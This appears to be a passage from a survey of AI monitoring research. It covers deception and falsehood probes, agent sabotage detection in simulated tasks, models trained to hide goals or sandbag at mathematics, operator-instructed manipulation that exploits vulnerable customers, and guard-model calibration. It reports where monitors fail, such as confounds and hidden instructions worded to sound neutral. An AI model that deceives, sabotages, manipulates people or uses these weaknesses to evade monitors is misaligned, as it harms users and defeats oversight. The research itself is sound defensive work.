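Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the agent tells the user it passed. The researchers may ask the same question with the pressure or incentive removed and get a different answer. Finally, training may have instilled the belief, because the model could not have fitted its training data without it. This is narrower than deception as defined at the start, since it leaves out misleading selections of true statements.

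In the leap-year case, a researcher would ask in several fresh conversations whether 1900 was a leap year. If the model answers "no" every time, its "yes" at turn 7 counts as a knowing falsehood. But the test can't rule out that the pressure changed the model's belief during that one conversation.

Most studies instruct a model to lie or train it to, since both are relatively easy. Training, however, can make it unclear whether the model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it by reflex. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model was supposed to believe secretly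 that its user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man in 23% of tests.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals their hidden beliefs. But establishing what a model believes is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only study lies they can already detect in some other way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues more generally that researchers lack the confidently labeled examples that a proper evaluation would need.

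### How a falsehood probe works

The simplest probe takes the activations h at one layer of the model and one token, usually a list of several thousand numbers, and computes a weighted sum:

s = w · h + b.

It then converts s to a number between 0 and 1 with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Developers collect transcripts labeled as falsehood or not and run the monitored model on each. Without changing that model, they adjust the weights w and the offset b until p is high on the falsehoods and low on the rest.

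Developers also have to decide where in the conversation to take the score. One option is to average over the tokens of the reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead append a short exchange that the user never sees. A program adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the answer itself, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The risk score is the difference between the probe's two outputs:

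score = p(after "Yes") − p(after "No").

If the reply was a lie, answering "Yes" when asked whether it was true is another lie and answering "No" is a confession, so the score should be high. Suppose the probe gives 0.80 after "Yes" and 0.25 after "No". The score is the difference, 0.55. A heated topic that raised both outputs by 0.10 would leave the score unchanged. The method takes slightly more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra exchange each time.

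### Probes that detect the instruction

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, is the forerunner of this work. They placed simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions. They tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading, and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies.

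The probe's reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. The correction didn't change how the probe ranked the replies, so the entire loss came from the change in threshold.

A more basic objection is that the "deceptive" and "honest" training examples contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction that precedes them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the inserted replies stated nothing, so the model had nothing to lie about. Probes of this type still separated the two instructions. When tested on a model's own replies in a game, they did not consistently rank its actual lies above its honest answers.

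*Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI misalignment, reports that Goldowsky-Dill's probes often raised false alarms on harmless falsehoods. Its tests included sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a deceptive line and a translator translating one. An operator would see such cases every day, since people use chat assistants to write fiction and translate dialogue.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They interpret this as evidence that the pairs capture deceptive intent, and that intent takes several forms. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108, so they advise operators to decide which type they are worried about. The control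 with empty replies suggests a less favorable explanation, that some of these probes detect little more than the wording of an instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough stress test. The researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false replies. When the true replies came from the plain assistant and the false ones from the characters, most of eight earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that comparison, a probe could separate the replies just by detecting the character description. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same description. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of a probe by Cooney and colleagues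 fell from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than chance.

Another of their tests shows what some of these probes were using. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It then gives either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as the more truthful, apparently because it obeyed the formatting instruction. (The exception had ranked replies backwards in the character test.)

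It's debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because the user receives the same false content either way. They also partly corrected for confounds by adding training examples with instructions to give the wrong answer and labeling each reply by whether it was correct. The resulting probe scored 0.976 on replies that shared a character description. Other confounds probably remain, since on Gemma 4, Cooney's probe passed all the tests for known confounds but scored only 0.171 on replies with shared descriptions.

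### Lies nobody asked for

Detectors that catch instructed lies can miss spontaneous ones, and this may be the most important gap for an operator. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, built detectors with overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive replies in their data followed an instruction to deceive. Only 9% were spontaneous for the smaller model and 4% for the larger, too few to affect the overall AUROC much. At the working threshold, the detectors flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies for the smaller model and 2% for the larger.

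These misses may be due as much to the labels as to the detectors. Many of the spontaneous lies mislead through euphemism or omission. In one case, an assistant was asked about the safety of donated shipments after explosives had passed through undetected. The "deceptive" reply disclosed this in nearly the same words as the "truthful" one, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether methods that detect prompted lying also work on models trained to lie. For a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies left unflagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. The probe still scored many lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat separated the two poorly. A judge model that could read the reasoning did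 best, with 0.82. That comparison favors the judge because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

All of these studies test detection. Their conversations are constructed or elicited in the laboratory, and none measured harm to a person.

### The FIBS study

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome the narrowness of earlier probes with more varied data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them ending in a knowing falsehood. They built about three-quarters of it by adding a question about honesty, with a true or false answer, to existing conversations. A lie followed by an honest confession therefore counts as honest, and an honest reply followed by a false confession counts as a falsehood. A probe has to compare the last answer with the rest of the conversation, and can't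 succeed by recognizing a suspicious topic. The researchers matched the two classes for length and number of messages, estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, and describe the data as largely artificial.

They trained probes for nine open models, from a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. Some probes were linear, while others combined information from six layers and every token of the last exchange. One of the latter, EFC, has about 3.2 million parameters on the largest Qwen model, compared with about 25,000 for the full set of linear probes.

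The main tests used AI agents with tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends for a trip. In half of the episodes, a hidden instruction gives the agent an additional task. In one of these, the agent schedules a payment of 5,000 to a stranger's account as "resort fees". A judge model marks the first step that serves the hidden task. That step and every later one count as failures, and all other steps, including those in honest episodes, count as harmless.

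Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors on the same steps from BashArena, a set of 628 computer administration tasks, at a false positive rate of 1% per step. The table shows the share of failing steps that each detector flagged.

| Monitored agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | Agent judging its own transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
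| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

The judges read the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum suspicion score to slightly more than 1% of its own harmless steps, so no threshold could meet the target. On the largest Qwen model, the EFC probe also beat the Kimi K3 judge by 25 to 28 percentage points on both BashArena and a second set of scenarios, SHADE-Arena. But when Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of failing steps, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%.

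The AUROCs were much closer. For the largest Qwen model in BashArena, the EFC probe scored 0.980 and Haiku scored 0.976. Nearly all the practical difference was at the low false positive rates an operator would want.

A simpler baseline is the model's own answer to the follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the probability the model gives to the admitting answer with the probability it gives to the denying one. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each large model flagged more failing steps than this self-report in both agent settings.

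These results are better evidence than the instruction-pair studies. The hidden instruction is present from the start of an episode, but the steps before the agent acts on it count as harmless, so a probe that only detected the instruction would wrongly flag those steps. The control is partial because the harmless class also includes honest episodes without the instruction.

The recall figures are harder to interpret. Each detector's threshold was set on the same episodes used to test it, which guarantees the 1% rate. A threshold set on separate episodes can badly overshoot its target, as Raghav's did. A probe also gets credit for flagging any step after the hidden task has begun, however late, so a recall of 73% does not mean the probe caught 73% of sabotage attempts, or caught them in time. The study tests detection in simulated environments, not in cases where real users lost money.

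### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases that a reader could not judge from the text alone. In one test, they asked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint favoring a different answer. They kept cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it in its visible reply, and paired them with cases in which the hint agreed with the model's original answer. The probe had to detect whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the strongest probe and the model's self-report both had nearly perfect AUROCs.

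The political test comes closest to measuring unprompted deception. The researchers asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions, which the models sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes answer by repeating the government's position. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. No prompt told these models to lie, so the falsehoods came from their training. The test was still easier than live use would be, because the researchers discarded every answer that a judge model rated between 10 and 90 on a falsehood scale of 0 to 100. The judge also assessed only whether an answer was false. The researchers' data therefore don't show directly that the models knew better, although their truthful answers to the same questions make it plausible.

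The last test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The same denial can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had found probes much less effective on such models, so the broader training data seems to have helped. Self-report did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. If that holds more widely, an outside customer who can see token probabilities may not need activations for this kind of question.

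Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the mathematics model, because that model may not believe it has the goal when someone asks. They support this with a second tool for interpreting activations, and the probe's AUROC also rose to 0.93 after they showed the model an example of its hidden behavior. The explanation is reasonable, but without independent evidence like this, a researcher could explain away any missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying.

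### Exploiting a customer's disclosure

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of manipulation detection, compares a model's advice with and without a goal instead of trying to establish what the model believes. It tested 15 models that advised customers on everyday choices between two options. Its method, Goal-Anchored Probing (GAP), records which option a model recommends without a goal, then instructs the model to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a goal, a model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

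Each customer message discloses distress, financial strain, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. A matched message states the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Jiang and colleagues say that a reply pushes if it steers the customer toward the operator's option, and exploits if it uses the disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. Sympathy alone doesn't count. They measure how far a goal makes a model target the vulnerable as

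τ = (change in exploitation among vulnerable customers) − (change among matched customers).

If a goal raised the rate from 5% to 25% for customers short of money and from 5% to 15% for the others, τ would be the difference between the two increases, or 10 percentage points. For nine open models given a plainly stated goal, τ was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do it. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

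Jiang and colleagues produced 619,600 labeled replies in 540 invented scenarios. For the detection tests, they trained small language models on replies that the open models wrote when given a plainly stated goal. The hardest task was distinguishing pushes that exploit a disclosure from ordinary sales talk.

| Detector | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Trained detector, reply only | 79% |
| Trained detector, customer's message and reply | 83% |
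| Best untrained judge models | 62% |

The test data were evenly balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors worked at least as well on GPT and Gemini models, which were not in the training data, as on the models that were. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from the training data. When one of the four situations was left out of training, AUROC on that situation was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four.

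A further experiment confirms that the reply alone can be insufficient. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and had the judges relabel the pair. In 4,226 cases, the judges labeled the same reply exploitative with one message but not with the other. On these cases, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time.

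The comparison with untrained judges needs some caution. Two judge models labeled the replies using detailed prompts that included a sentence-by-sentence check for exploitation, and the trained detectors may have an advantage partly because they learned this particular labeling rule. The two judges also agreed only moderately on exploitation (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the detection tests left out every reply on which they disagreed. On a sample of replies where two human annotators agreed, the judges' shared label matched the annotators' label in 96% of cases.

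For open models, the detector also missed a larger share of exploitative pushes toward vulnerable customers (15% to 29%, depending on the vulnerability) than toward the matched customers (8% to 16%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words when the customer is in distress.

Identifying the operator as the cause is a separate task. Detectors trained on plainly stated goals could usually identify whether a push came from an operator's instruction. When the instruction also told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, AUROC fell to 0.61 on the open models and 0.53 on the closed ones. Training on a mixture of instruction styles raised AUROC on the closed models to 0.84. An operator who monitors its own assistant can read the instruction, so this weakness matters mainly to regulators and hosting platforms.

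GAP tests detection in single exchanges and does not measure what a customer would do next. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments with human participants. In one, by Sabour and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated them as helpful. In another, with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how successful it was. A monitor that correctly flags exploitative wording may therefore be poor at identifying which customers were harmed.

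### Emotional escalation and attachment

Some harm builds up without a sales goal or an openly harmful sentence. An assistant can keep affirming a person's despair, for example. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, propose a score for this called GAUGE. At each token of a reply, the program records how probable the model considers each word in a list of emotion words, whether or not the model uses it. Averaging over the reply gives a vector z. From dialogues labeled safe or harmful, the researchers compute a reference vector λ that points toward the harmful pattern. The main risk score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

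score = cos(λ, z).

The calculation reuses probabilities that the model already produces, and it slowed generation by 2 to 3%. Park and colleagues tested GAUGE on the emotional and mental health risk parts of DiaSafety, a public benchmark of 10,000 dialogues. GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

A second test produced far more impressive figures, but it included no harmless prompts, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The test used 299 prompts from MinorBench, a hand-built set of requests that would be unsuitable for a child. GAUGE let through 6% of them and Llama Guard 97%.

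Park and colleagues' benchmark tests whether GAUGE can classify existing dialogues, which is detection, although they describe GAUGE as tracking how a reply steers a person's future emotions. They did not follow anyone's distress over time. They also warn that a reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may score high because of its negative words, so the monitor could penalize an assistant for being supportive.

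*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) is about one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. Claude wrote 30 conversations for the study. The user forms such an attachment in ten of them, the chatbot is sycophantic but no attachment forms in another ten, and the last ten have neither. A Claude model then read each conversation message by message and voted five times on whether it was parasocial.

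| Votes needed to block | Parasocial blocked | Sycophantic wrongly blocked | Neutral wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row is weak evidence. With no false alarms in 20 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the attachment may also be more obvious than in real conversations. Under the looser rules, the judge mostly confused attachment with flattery, much as conceding can be confused with sympathizing when labeling capitulation.

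Under the strict rule, the alarms came within the first three messages. In one case, the user's opening message triggered the alarm by calling the chatbot the only source the user still trusted. Since the label covers the whole conversation, an alarm at that point is in effect a forecast, based on the user's state of mind before the chatbot has done anything. The conversations are invented, and no person's attachment or well-being was measured.

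### The evidence compared with capitulation

Capitulation has firmer labels than deception or manipulation because researchers can check for a known answer or a leaked string, and several studies have at least tried to predict which turns will fail. Deception detection is well developed. The FIBS probes work on several large models at a low false positive rate, and the political test suggests that they can catch some lies the model was not told to tell. However, the labels depend on inferring what the model believes, most of the sabotage was instructed, and none of these studies predicts a lie a turn ahead. The evidence on manipulation is the weakest of the three. GAP shows that trained detectors can recognize exploitative wording in a single reply, but GAUGE ranks dialogues only modestly better than chance, and the parasocial classifier has been tested on only 30 invented dialogues. None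 of this work links a score to harm suffered by an actual person. After setting the threshold on its own traffic, an operator could reasonably use a deception probe to trigger a closer look at what an assistant has just done. For now, manipulation scores are better suited to choosing which conversations a human reviewer should read.

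## Turning scores into probabilities

An operator can read a risk score of 0.63 as a 63% chance of failure only if the monitor is calibrated. Guard models, judges and probes don't necessarily produce calibrated scores, so the operator has to measure how far the scores differ from failure rates and correct them.

### What the raw numbers mean

A guard model assigns a raw value, called a logit, to every token it could output next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get a score, which keeps only the logits of the two verdict words. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and v is the logit of "safe", then

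p = e^u / (e^u + e^v).

When u exceeds v by 2, for example, p is 0.88. This is the probability that the guard picks one word over the other, which can differ greatly from the probability of harm. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, a user message consisting of a single space, and its probability for "safe" was 75.5%. When the message was just the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%, though that message is equally harmless. When they tested it on a blank reply, the average probability of "safe" was 62.1% if the user's request was safe and 29.0% if it was not. Part of the reply's score therefore came from the user's message, which is a problem for monitoring the AI.

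Software can divide a judge model's 0-to-100 rating by 100 and treat the result as a probability, but a rating of 80 may mean that a failure is severe rather than likely. Some developers instead prompt the judge for a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) points out that this confidence must be converted into a probability of failure. A judge that answers "no failure" with 95% confidence is giving a 5% chance of failure.

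The formula given earlier, the sigmoid function (written σ from here on), converts a probe's weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. But the score reflects the mix of cases in the training data. Half of the FIBS transcripts end in a falsehood, so a probe fitted to them will tend to give scores that are much too high for live traffic, where falsehoods are rarer. Correcting for a changed base rate is a separate step.

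### Measuring the mismatch

A reliability diagram shows how far scores are from observed frequencies. The operator collects turns with known outcomes, groups them into bins by score, and plots each bin's failure rate against its average score. For a perfectly calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and failure rate:

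ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |f(b) − s(b)|.

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of turns, n(b) is the number in bin b, f(b) is the share of them that failed, and s(b) is their average score.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better for both measures, but only the Brier score also reflects ranking.

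Suppose reviewers label 1,000 turns and find 22 failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, every turn in a bin has the same score.

| Score | Turns | Failures | Failure rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.65 |

The ECE is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.65, or 0.046, and the Brier score is 0.036. The 20 turns an operator would act on first have scores that are 65 percentage points too high, but the ECE still looks good because those turns make up only 2% of the total and barely affect the average. A useless monitor that scored every turn 0 would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.022, both better than this monitor's.

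This happens with real guards too. Liu and colleagues tested nine on GPT-4's replies to jailbreak attempts, and all nine had an ECE of 0.0%. The attacks had failed, and clear refusals are easy to classify, so the result is little evidence of how well the guards would score a harmful reply.

An operator should therefore check the highest-scoring bins separately. One option is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.65 here. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests it for safety applications but warns that it is noisy when bins contain few cases. Five failures in 20 turns are compatible with a true failure rate from about 9% to 49%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 290 labeled turns from the top bin. Reviewers can label extra high-scoring turns without biasing the estimate if they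 choose them at random from within the bin.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) instead splits the error by true label. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The split reveals a model that flags nearly everything. But it doesn't test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated monitor can show large errors within each label. If a monitor gives 100 turns a score of 0.25 and 25 of them fail, the score is correct for the whole group but looks far too low for those 25 alone.

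### Three ways to recalibrate

The standard calibration methods all estimate the failure rate at each raw score and use that rate as the new score. Fitting them requires turns with known outcomes that the developers did not use to train the monitor. Turns from one conversation resemble one another, so the operator should keep them in the same set when splitting the data for fitting and testing.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds, logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and positive above it. Temperature scaling divides them by a single number T:

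p′ = σ(logit(p) / T).

A fitting program finds the T that makes the observed outcomes most probable. A T above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. No score can cross 0.5, so this method can't lower the 0.90 in the example to the correct 0.25. The best T there is 0.94, which raises the 0.90 to 0.91, because the fit depends mostly on the 900 low-scoring turns, whose scores need to come down.

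Platt scaling adds a shift:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

The best fit in the example has a = 0.60 and b = −2.19. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this log-odds version because scores that are already calibrated can pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. It also divides the data into ten parts and corrects each part with a fit to the other nine, so that no outcome influences its own corrected score. With very few failures, the fit can become too extreme. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) addresses this by replacing the target of 1 for failures with (n + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of failures, and the target of 0 for the m other cases with 1 / (m + 2). With five failures, the target of 1 becomes 0.86.

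Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never goes down. It sorts the cases by score and starts with their outcomes, say 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the method replaces both with their average and repeats until no drops remain. The result here is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The two highest scores now have a probability of 1 on the basis of only two cases, which shows why the method needs much more data. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling needs fewer cases but fits poorly if the true curve doesn't have the shape it assumes, while isotonic regression is more flexible but overfits small samples.

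| Raw score | Failure rate | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 25% | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Isotonic regression matches the observed rates exactly, even unreliable ones such as a 25% rate measured on only 20 turns. Platt scaling is probably the best starting point for most monitors of rare failures.

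None of these methods can fix a poor ranking. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a > 0, are strictly increasing functions, so they keep turns in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two turns either, but its flat stretches can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly.

Calibration need not change which turns trigger alarms if the operator adjusts the threshold to match. A threshold just below 0.90 on the raw score catches the same 20 turns as one just below 0.29 after Platt scaling. An operator who recalibrated but kept an old threshold of 0.5 would get no alarms. Even after calibration, the number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

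### How well guard models are calibrated

In their 2024 study, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets of harmful and harmless requests and replies. Their version of ECE compares a guard's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts are right, so a risk score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence in "safe". Most verdicts from Llama Guard and WildGuard, another open guard model, had confidence above 90%. Even the lowest average ECE was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on replies. Calibration also depended on which AI had written the replies. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from another model, Solar, though these samples had only 69 and 45 replies.

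Liu and colleagues then tested several corrections. Temperature scaling, fitted on a separate dataset, lowered the average error on replies for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. Contextual calibration, which requires no labels, divides the guard's probabilities by those it gives for a blank input. It helped five of six guards on requests but raised the error of MD-Judge, the guard best calibrated on replies, from 11.4% to 33.3%. For an operator, the most useful finding is that temperature scaling can work better when fitted on data from the same source as the replies being scored. On replies from one dataset, the temperature fitted on separate data raised Llama Guard 3's error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from the same dataset lowered it to 8.6%.

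In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 newer guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of a text's words and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The sigmoid function then converts the difference between the two log-probabilities into a score. This conversion assumes that half of all cases are unsafe.

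The table shows average results for six of the guards. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Guard | ECE | Log loss | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
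| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.1263 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

Qwen3Guard ranks best but has the highest calibration error of the six. Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these than LLaDA-Guard. ECE can miss this kind of error. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high.

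Despite its advantage on average, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On the dataset of harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito, its ECE was 0.151, twice that of Llama Guard 3. That dataset may be the most relevant for an operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless. The comparison also uses uncorrected scores, so an operator with labeled data could recalibrate Qwen3Guard and keep its better ranking.

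General language models prompted to act as moderators start out worse calibrated than guard models. Hu tested six general models and four guards on the same items and found that all six were overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.205, compared with about 0.13 for the guards. Temperature scaling reduced the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. This improvement may not carry over to rare failures. Temperature scaling can't shift all scores in the same direction, and Hu's test had less need for such a shift because about half the items were harmful. Low calibration error is also a poor reason to choose a monitor, because OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked but missed 54% of the harmful items.

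Developers can also train a guard to predict probabilities from the start. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained ProbGuard to predict the share of sampled continuations of a partial reply that a judge model labels unsafe, which is much the same target that Kavumba and colleagues used. On one dataset, its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the strongest competitor, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard was not trained to predict this share, and any systematic errors by the judge carry over into ProbGuard's probabilities.

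These datasets mainly label harmful content rather than capitulation or deception by the AI, so an operator would have to measure calibration again for those failures.

### Judges that use only a few ratings

A 0-to-100 scale has 101 possible values, but language models use few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common ones covered 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. A 0-to-20 scale separated right from wrong answers better for every model. These models were rating their own answers, but *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern of inflated scores and frequent ties when models rated other models' replies.

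Ties limit the operator's choice of threshold. Suppose a judge rates 0.4% of harmless turns at 95, none higher, and another 3% at 90. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless turns has to settle for 0.4%, because also flagging the turns rated 90 would raise the rate to 3.4%. Recalibration can assign a better probability to each rating, but it can't separate turns with the same rating. Ties also make recalibration riskier. In tests on combined judge scores, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default.

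Sun and colleagues tested stated confidence on 25 combinations of model and dataset. It ranked cases well but gave between 1 and 13 usable thresholds. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence gave only two. Asking the model ten narrower questions and combining the answers with logistic regression increased the number to 228, with about the same ranking quality. However, this method takes ten calls per case, and it made the ranking much worse for some strong models.

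A solution that takes less computation is to ask the judge a yes-or-no question and read the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that 68% to 96% of these probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. These scores look just as coarse, but most are not exact ties, so a threshold can still separate 0.991 from 0.998. Customers of a closed model can often use this method too, since an interface that shows only the 20 most probable tokens gave almost identical rankings. Some reasoning models don't provide token probabilities, which leaves only stated ratings or repeated questions.

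### Calibration turn by turn

A score can be well calibrated on average but wrong at particular points in a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, introduced ECE@T, which measures this by calculating ECE only from replies at turn T. They asked models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its reply.

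On one set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error rose from 6.4% at turn 1 to 26.4% at turn 2, as the model became overconfident after a single persuasive message. Averaged over three datasets, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose. Platt scaling didn't solve the problem, with an error of 12.9% at turn 1 and 26.4% at turn 2.

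Zhang and colleagues also trained two probes on the model's hidden states. They trained the first for low error across all turns together. On the trivia questions, its overall ECE was 8.4%, but its error at turn 2 was 21.3%. They trained the second to match the accuracy of similar replies at the same turn, and its error was 5.0% at turn 1 and 2.3% at turn 2.

These results are about a model's confidence in its own answers, so they don't show that a separate monitor's risk scores become less accurate under persuasion. They apply directly only to monitors that use the model's own confidence as a signal, since that signal may be least reliable when a user is pressing for a wrong answer. The method of checking calibration separately at each turn also applies to other monitors.

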